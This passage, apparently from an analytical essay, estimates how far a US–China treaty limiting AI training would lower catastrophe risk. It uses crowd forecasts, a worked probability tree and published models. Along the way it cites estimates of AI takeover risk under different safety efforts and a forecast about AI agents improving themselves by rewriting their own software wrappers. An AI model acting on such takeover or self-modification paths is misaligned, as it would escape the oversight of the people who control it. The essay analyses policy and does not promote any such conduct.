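| Party to | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |

The forecasts for 2030 have fallen, but they should fall a little each month in which nothing happens. If a 35% chance over five years is spread evenly, about 30% is left after nine months, so elapsed time explains roughly half of the drop from 35% to 26%. It explains all of the drop from 20% to 16% on the other question.

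The drop from 70% to 50% for 2040 needs another explanation, since losing nine months out of 15 years should hardly matter. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about relations between the two countries. But only 19 people had answered in January 2025, when Metaculus still showed 71% for 2040, and only 26 had by October. With so few forecasters, a handful of new or revised answers can move the median a lot.

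Dividing the "party to" forecasts by the "signed" ones gives the share of signed treaties that the crowd seemed to expect to bind both countries. The ratios are 57%, 52% and 53% for late 2024, and 62% and 63% for October 2025, when 22 people answered the "party to" question. These roughly agree with the treaty record, which supports about 67% for an agreement that has to last five years and 50% for one that has to last ten. The agreement is weak confirmation, because different groups of people answered the two questions and many of them probably had the same history in mind. Delay also explains part of the gap between the "signed" and "party to" forecasts, since a treaty signed in 2029 might not be in force by 2030. An estimator who uses the ratio should substitute it for the probability of entry into force, not multiply the two.

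The higher numbers in the table are for an agreement that is easier to reach. A treaty that only required countries to report their large training runs would presumably count as monitoring, even though it wouldn't limit those runs. If the 26% chance of signature before 2030 is spread evenly over time, the chance before 2029 is about 20%, more than twice the 9% for an agreement that limits frontier AI.

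Manifold, a website where people bet play money, had a market on a stricter outcome, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. In March 2026, it stood at 23% for the period to the end of 2033, or about 3.4% a year. This is close to the 3.7% a year implied by the Metaculus forecast of 9%. If the yearly chance stayed at 3.5%, the chance of an agreement within ten years would be 30%, the same as the invented figure for signature in the running example.

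The Manifold price deserves less weight than the Metaculus forecast. Only nine people had traded, and someone who thinks 23% is too high may have to tie up play money until 2034 to profit from it. The market's rules are also looser than its title, since it can resolve "yes" without China if, for example, the US and the EU adopt a moratorium and commit to enforcing it on everyone else. Whoever resolves it will have to decide what counts as "serious" enforcement and a "credible" threat.

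### The 2023 workshop

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports median forecasts on treaties and American policy from a workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute. Participants gave a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. They gave lower chances that each country's president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025: 8.5% for the US and 5% for China.

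They were also pessimistic about domestic rules, giving a 15% chance to US limits on computing capacity by 2027 and a 7% chance to compulsory chip software that tracks use by 2028. But they gave US compute limits by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, compared with 10% if it didn't. This supports the earlier argument that alarm affects several links at once.

However, the workshop defined a moderate catastrophe broadly, as any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. Participants thought one was 80% likely by 2030. An event that forecasters already expect can't raise their forecast much when it happens, so the tripling probably overstates what an ordinary incident would do. On Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient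 even if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

### Risk with and without a treaty

A treaty estimate also needs a forecast of how much safer an agreement would make the world, and few exist. The workshop came closest by asking about the risk that AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting their own "wrappers", the software that lets an agent's language model plan and act. Participants put the chance of this at 90% if the US didn't restrict how programs can call a model, 67% if it did, and 60% if it also banned the release of powerful open models.

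These restrictions would cut the chance by 26% and 33%. Those figures are close to the 0.3 suggested earlier for the effectiveness of a treaty of unknown timing and strictness, but only by coincidence. The workshop asked about self-improvement, which isn't a catastrophe in itself, and about rules in one country.

In another forecast, twelve people on Metaculus estimated when AIs would be able to develop AI software. They predicted July 2028 if the US restricted compute before 2026 and April 2027 if it didn't, a difference of 15 months. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years after that point, a 15-month delay would remove about an eighth of it from the decade. The US imposed no restriction, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast and its accuracy can't be checked. The same will be true of forecasts about treaties that governments never adopt.

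In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chance that AI systems take over the world at different levels of effort to prevent it. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. It rises to about 45% under Plan D, in which a small team inside each company works on safety with limited computing power, and to 75% under Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort.

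Going from Plan D to Plan A therefore removes 84% of the risk, far more than the 50% used in the running example. Greenblatt has since said the reduction would be significantly smaller. His newer figures, which use slightly different definitions, are about 45% for Plan D and 19% for Plan A, a cut of 58%. The change within a year shows how uncertain such numbers are, even for someone who has thought about them a lot.

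Both percentages are better seen as upper limits on effectiveness. In Plan A, governments and companies take the danger seriously, and they would probably adopt some of the same safety measures without a treaty. Comparing the two plans attributes the benefits of all those measures to the treaty, which is the same mistake as comparing the average risk in worlds with and without a treaty.

A better question would keep governments' level of alarm fixed. For example, a forecaster could estimate the risk if governments are frightened and sign an agreement, and the risk if they are equally frightened but the talks fail over inspections. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method that could be adapted for this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent forecasting record. The interviews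 produced 75 questions whose answers would most change the participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

A forecaster's overall risk estimate must also equal the average of their estimates with and without a treaty, weighted by how likely they think a treaty is. If it doesn't, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Baseline risk is at least as uncertain as the effect of a treaty. In October 2025, 140 Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of human-level AI, while Greenblatt estimates a 45% chance of AI takeover under Plan D. Some of the gap exists because takeover and extinction are different outcomes. Still, an agreement that halved the risk would lower the first estimate by 1 percentage point and the second by about 22.

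### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The resolved questions are weak evidence of whether crowds can forecast treaties. One part of the "party to" question was whether a treaty would bind both the US and China by 2025. None did, and the crowd scored 98.2 points, according to Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). A perfect score is 100, and always answering 50% earns 0. But the question had opened only ten months earlier, when hardly anyone expected a treaty that fast, and a constant forecast of 5% would have scored about 93.

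On another Metaculus question, 11 people gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. The US did so, and no treaty followed. This too shows only that the forecasters recognised a very unlikely event.

Testing the 9% forecast properly would take many similar questions. If each had a 9% chance of resolving "yes", 20 questions would all resolve "no" 15% of the time, and the chance of that would fall below 5% only with 32 or more. The US and the Soviet Union or Russia signed only nine arms control treaties with each other in about 40 years, so nobody will get a good test of great-power treaty forecasts soon.

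Forecasts about AI policy have missed in both directions. The workshop gave only a 15% chance that the US would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. Five months later, President Biden ordered them to report runs above 10^26 operations. That order arguably counts, although Trump revoked it in January 2025. The workshop also gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly promise to constrain their development or deployment of AI before 2027. A similar market with a deadline a year earlier, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, had fallen to 16% by May 2025, with eight traders.

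Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Carlsmith had superforecasters estimate the premises of his argument about AI risk. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, their answers implied a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Asked more directly, the same people gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2200, which implies at least 2.4% overall. The later deadline explains some of the difference, and the rest is what Yudkowsky would predict from a long chain of premises. This is probably a smaller problem for Guest's chain, which has only two steps.

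The Metaculus forecast of 9% deserves the most weight because it is recent, drew the most forecasters of the treaty questions and concerns limits. A strict limit on training is less likely than a limit of any kind, perhaps half as likely. Halving the yearly chance of 3.5% gives 16% over ten years. Guest's chain gives roughly 10–17%, which is half of 21–35%, if governments have a 50% chance of becoming alarmed and four to six years are then available. The estimate from the negotiating times of past treaties was 12%.

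These answers agree partly because the halving and the 50% are judgements, and different choices could give 5% or 30%. For a strict US–China limit signed within ten years, 0.15 seems a better middle value than the 0.3 in the running example.

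## Simulation: a complete estimate for a US–China limit on AI training

Over ten years, the US and China seem about 15% likely to sign a strict limit on AI training and about 30% likely to sign some kind of limit. The estimate here uses 25%, for a limit whose strictness nobody has settled. All the inputs are illustrative, although the evidence for each link influenced them:

- baseline risk: 10% over ten years;
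- signature: 0.25;
- in force, given signature: 0.55, roughly what the crowd forecasts imply;
- compliance, given that it is in force: 0.6;
- effectiveness: 0.35.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries sign | 0.25 | 25% |
| The limit also takes force and lasts | 0.25 × 0.55 | 13.75% |
| Both countries also comply | 0.1375 × 0.6 | 8.25% |
| Share of baseline risk removed | 0.0825 × 0.35 | 2.9% |
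| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 0.029 × 10% | 0.29 percentage points |

The tree also includes outcomes in which the limit partly fails. Suppose other governments detect and stop half of all violations, and the risk in those cases is 20% below the baseline. The other half stay hidden and raise the risk to 20% above the baseline. A signed agreement that never enters into force lowers the risk by 5%.

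| Outcome | Probability | Change in risk | Share of baseline risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The countries never sign | 0.75 | none | 0 |
| They sign, but the limit never takes force | 0.1125 | −5% | 0.56% |
| In force, and both comply | 0.0825 | −35% | 2.89% |
| In force, violation stopped | 0.0275 | −20% | 0.55% |
| In force, violation hidden | 0.0275 | +20% | −0.55% |
| Total | 1 | | 3.45% |

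The total reduction is about 3.5% of the baseline risk, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 10% to 9.66%. The two violation rows cancel only because the example makes them equal in size.

Some of the inputs are optimistic. The record of past violations supported a detection probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and at 0.2 the total falls to 2.8%. The statistical studies suggested that a treaty prevents about 40% of would-be violations. Setting compliance to 0.4 gives a total of 2.5%, or 1.5% if the detection probability is also 0.2.

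The middle values for signature (0.25) and effectiveness (0.35) also don't describe the same treaty. A strict text might have a signature probability of 0.15 and an effectiveness of 0.5, which gives 2.8%. A limit on training alone might have 0.3 and 0.22, which gives 2.9%. Both results are lower than the 3.5% from combining the middle values.

### Changing one link at a time

| Link | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | Difference (points) |
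| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | 0.1–0.5 | 1.4% | 6.9% | 5.5 |
| Effectiveness | 0.05–0.7 | 1.0% | 6.3% | 5.4 |
| Compliance | 0.3–0.9 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2.9 |
| In force | 0.4–0.9 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 2.0 |

Signature and effectiveness influence the estimate almost equally. Moving signature from the low end of its range to the high end adds slightly more percentage points, but doing the same with effectiveness multiplies the estimate by 6.5, compared with 5 for signature. The limit removes 0.4% of the baseline risk with every link at its lowest value and 29% with every link at its highest.

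The simulation varies all the links together, drawing each one independently from its range with every value equally likely. The total averages 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The average is higher than the main estimate of 3.5% because three of the ranges have midpoints above the values used in that estimate. Effectiveness alone accounts for 39% of the variance, signature for 29%, compliance for 13% and entry into force for 5%. The other 15% comes from interactions between links.

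Baseline risk affects the absolute result more than any link does, though it doesn't affect these percentages. The limit removes 0.07 percentage points of risk if the baseline is the 2% that Metaculus forecasters gave for extinction, and 1.6 points if it is Greenblatt's 45% for AI takeover.

### When the ranking changes

The ranking depends partly on who chose the ranges. Of the two readers in the next table, one trusts the forecasts of whether the treaty will be signed but thinks a demanding treaty could lead to almost any level of cheating. The other is confident that limits on computing power work but has no idea what the two governments will do.

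| Link | Reader unsure about cheating | Effect on total (points) | Reader unsure about politics | Effect on total (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | 0.15–0.3 | 2.1 | 0.05–0.6 | 7.6 |
| In force | 0.45–0.65 | 0.8 | 0.4–0.7 | 1.2 |
| Compliance | 0.1–0.9 | 3.9 | 0.4–0.8 | 1.9 |
| Effectiveness | 0.2–0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.8 |

Compliance ranks first for one reader and signature for the other. Effectiveness nearly tied for first in the original ranking, but it ranks last for the reader who trusts compute limits.

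An advocate needs to know how far a link can move. Raising signature by one percentage point adds 0.14 points to the total, compared with 0.08 for effectiveness, 0.05 for compliance and 0.04 for entry into force. But signature may also be the hardest to raise. Suppose a few years of work could achieve the following:

| Work | Effect on the links | Gain in total (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomacy and public campaigning | Signature from 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.4 |
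| A text that needs only two ratifications, exchanged on one day | In force from 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Inspection technology and a response agreed in advance | Compliance from 0.6 to 0.7, detection from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Adding research restrictions to the text | Effectiveness from 0.35 to 0.5 | 1.2 |

Research restrictions look best, but governments would be less willing to sign a treaty that contained them. If the probability of signature fell from 0.25 to 0.2, the gain from the restrictions would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.3, and below about 0.18 they would do more harm than good. Inspection technology mostly avoids this problem.

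The ranking changes again if an accident could raise the values of several links at once. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an accident alarms governments. If it does, signature is 0.7, entry into force 0.7 and compliance 0.75. If not, they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.55. Effectiveness is 0.35 either way. The averages are the same as in the main estimate, but the total rises from 3.5% to 4.4%, and the alarmed case accounts for 79% of it.

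In this version, the chance of alarm matters more than signature, entry into force or compliance did separately. Raising it from 5% to 50% raises the total from 1.8% to 7.6%. Effectiveness matters even more: moving it across its original range raises the total from 1.0% to 8.3%. If alarm gets a treaty signed and kept, the limit's design matters more, because the countries reach full compliance in 11% of cases rather than 8%.

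### Published models

Gan also simulates how much a pause would reduce the risk, using the model of a leader and a follower six months behind it. The leader needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts. The danger comes partly from using powerful systems and partly from training stronger ones that nobody understands yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

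The results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes. Gan's main version assumes that the winner can end the danger from the other country's AI, for example by intervening. The alternative is that both countries continue until they finish:

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If both countries run to completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
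| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader alone caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader alone does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

For the 24-month pause, the implied effectiveness is about 91% in the main version and 20% in the alternative. In the tree, these would give totals of 8.1% and 2.2%. Gan calls the first-finisher rule a substantive assumption, and the results in the table support that. An estimator who doubts that either country could safely stop the other's AI should stay near the lower figure.

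In Gan's model, the follower does less productive safety research than the leader. An agreement that required the follower to match the leader's safety research would lower the risk after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6% in the main version. It would also make cooperation more valuable to both countries and cheating less tempting, so they could sustain the agreement until month 25.5 of the pause instead of month 18.9. If negotiators could get the same inspectors to check the safety work, this requirement would improve both effectiveness and compliance at little extra expense.

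*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates whether another month of delay is worthwhile. In its example, a lab starting development faces a 75% risk of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of safety research lowers that hazard by 8.6%, or about 0.119, while living with existing systems for the extra month adds only 0.002. The reduction is therefore about 50 times the increase. This comparison assumes that the lab then resumes at exactly its old pace, and the paper acknowledges that growing computing power breaks this assumption.

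In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the AI Futures Project's US–China plan, Daniel Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI if the present race continued. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan is carried out, and his team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If the risk without the plan is 50%, carrying it out would remove 70% of that risk, or 3.5–14% after accounting for the chance that it happens. The low end equals the total in the tree, but Kokotajlo's plan is less likely and much more effective. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that he has already changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan.

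Aarne and Petrie calculate when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. They assume that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 and that racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A state would then need odds of about three to one on winning to gain by cheating. This follows if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, since a 74% chance of winning gives 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74, or about 1. If winning were worth 3, a 37% chance would be enough. They acknowledge this sensitivity, and it is one reason the range for compliance is wide.

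Other models put a value on the risk reduction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values an American life at $10 million, the figure US agencies typically use. Its main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk over ten years, even without counting future generations. When Jones draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best spending still averages above 8% of GDP. Spending nothing is best in some cases, mostly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

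If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its risk by 0.345 percentage points is worth about $34,500 to each American at the $10 million figure, or about 4% of GDP a year for ten years. A treaty that costs less than that would be worth it on these inputs, but its costs include any benefits of AI that it delays. Jones's earlier work found that people should accept fairly large risks if AI also lowered mortality. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, an informal calculation, puts the loss from a bad AI future at $10^18 and assumes that a good one is worth far more. Estimates that use values this large mostly reflect what the estimator believes about the far future.

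### How an agreement could raise the risk

So far only hidden violations have raised the risk. The next table shows how high the risk under each outcome would have to be, with the rest unchanged, for the effort to produce no overall reduction in risk.

| Outcome | Risk in the estimate | Risk that brings the total to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The countries never sign | 10% | 10.5% |
| They sign, but the limit never takes force | 9.5% | 12.6% |
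| In force, and both comply | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| In force, violation stopped | 8% | 20.5% |
| In force, violation hidden | 12% | 24.5% |

The most common objection to a limit is that it would give the lead to whoever ignored it. Gan's simulation supports this objection for some limits that only the leader follows. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when its systems are most powerful, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

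That increase more than doubles the cumulative hazard. The same proportional increase in hazard would raise a 10% baseline risk to about 20%. If every hidden violation were that dangerous, the total would fall from 3.5% to 1.1% but remain positive. A covert project would probably be smaller and slower than Gan's follower, which races openly with all its chips.

Roussel and colleagues describe a similar outcome, "subversion", in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the country behind sees a small chance to overtake and races. This is more of a worry for a unilateral pause than for an agreement with inspections, but the two can be hard to tell apart if one government slows down as a gesture during negotiations.

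One reply is that the follower depends on the leader. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies largely on American progress. Gan's model includes the same dependence, and in it a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk to 29%. If the leader instead put a fixed 5% of its compute into making its AI more capable and 25% into safety from the start, the global risk would fall only to 41%. The timing of the restraint seems to explain the difference, since the fixed split spreads the delay over the whole period. If better security halved the amount of the leader's knowledge that reached the follower, the leader could pause for about 15 months rather than 12 before being overtaken, and the risk would fall to 18%.

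**Concentrated power.** Inspectors, chip registers and research bans would give governments new powers, and those powers would have to grow as training became cheaper. A ban that lasted for decades could require very intrusive surveillance. Scher and colleagues think the present race carries the greater risk of authoritarianism. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan is meant to reduce the danger by making companies publish their research and by letting firms in several countries reach similar capabilities. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator.

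Publishing everything also carries a risk. A commenter on the plan's launch post argued that open research would probably lead to an algorithm good enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing ideas. One reply was that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another was that if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. The right choice depends on whether dangerous ideas would come mainly from small groups, and nobody has good evidence on that.

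Whether the estimate should include the risk of concentrated power depends on the definition of catastrophe. If it is included, and the limit adds the same amount of this risk whenever it is in force, the added risk would have to reach 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the baseline, to cancel the limit's benefits.

**A sudden catch-up.** Computing power would keep growing during a pause on training unless the agreement limited chips too. In Gan's simulation, a leader that restarts after 36 months completes 18 months' worth of development in 3.6 months. Kokotajlo expects that if a deal collapsed, the countries would race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power as before. Algorithms could also improve suddenly, and one commenter noted that a breakthrough would have a larger effect if the world had held back algorithms while building many more chips.

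Gan's estimated risk still falls to 2.3% after the 36-month pause, because three years of safety research outweigh the faster restart. This result depends on safety research done on weaker models protecting people from stronger ones. Some people would therefore prefer to pause later, when there are more capable models to study. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a later pause could easily come too late.

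An agreement could also limit the catch-up directly. Kokotajlo suggests that if the deal collapses, all data centres built after it should be destroyed. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new sites, or build its own new sites in a third country, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This would be a lot to ask of companies that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on those sites. Past treaties offer little help, since none of those Finke surveyed, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, sets conditions under which the whole treaty ends.

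A catch-up race would cancel the benefits only if they were fairly fragile. If half of the agreements that both countries comply with later ended in a faster race, that race would need to carry a risk of about 14.9%, compared with the baseline of 10%, to bring the total risk reduction to zero. A ten-year estimate can miss this harm because it counts a catastrophe postponed to year 11 as one avoided.

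The smallest margin in the table is for the outcome in which the countries never sign. Because that outcome has a 75% probability, a rise in its risk from 10% to 10.5% would cancel the entire risk reduction from the successful cases. Failed talks could cause such a rise by prompting a rush to finish training runs, or by leading governments to delay domestic rules while they waited for a treaty. If a failed campaign instead lowered the risk to 9.9%, the total reduction would rise from 3.5% to 4.2%, about the same gain as from raising the probability of signature from 0.25 to 0.3.
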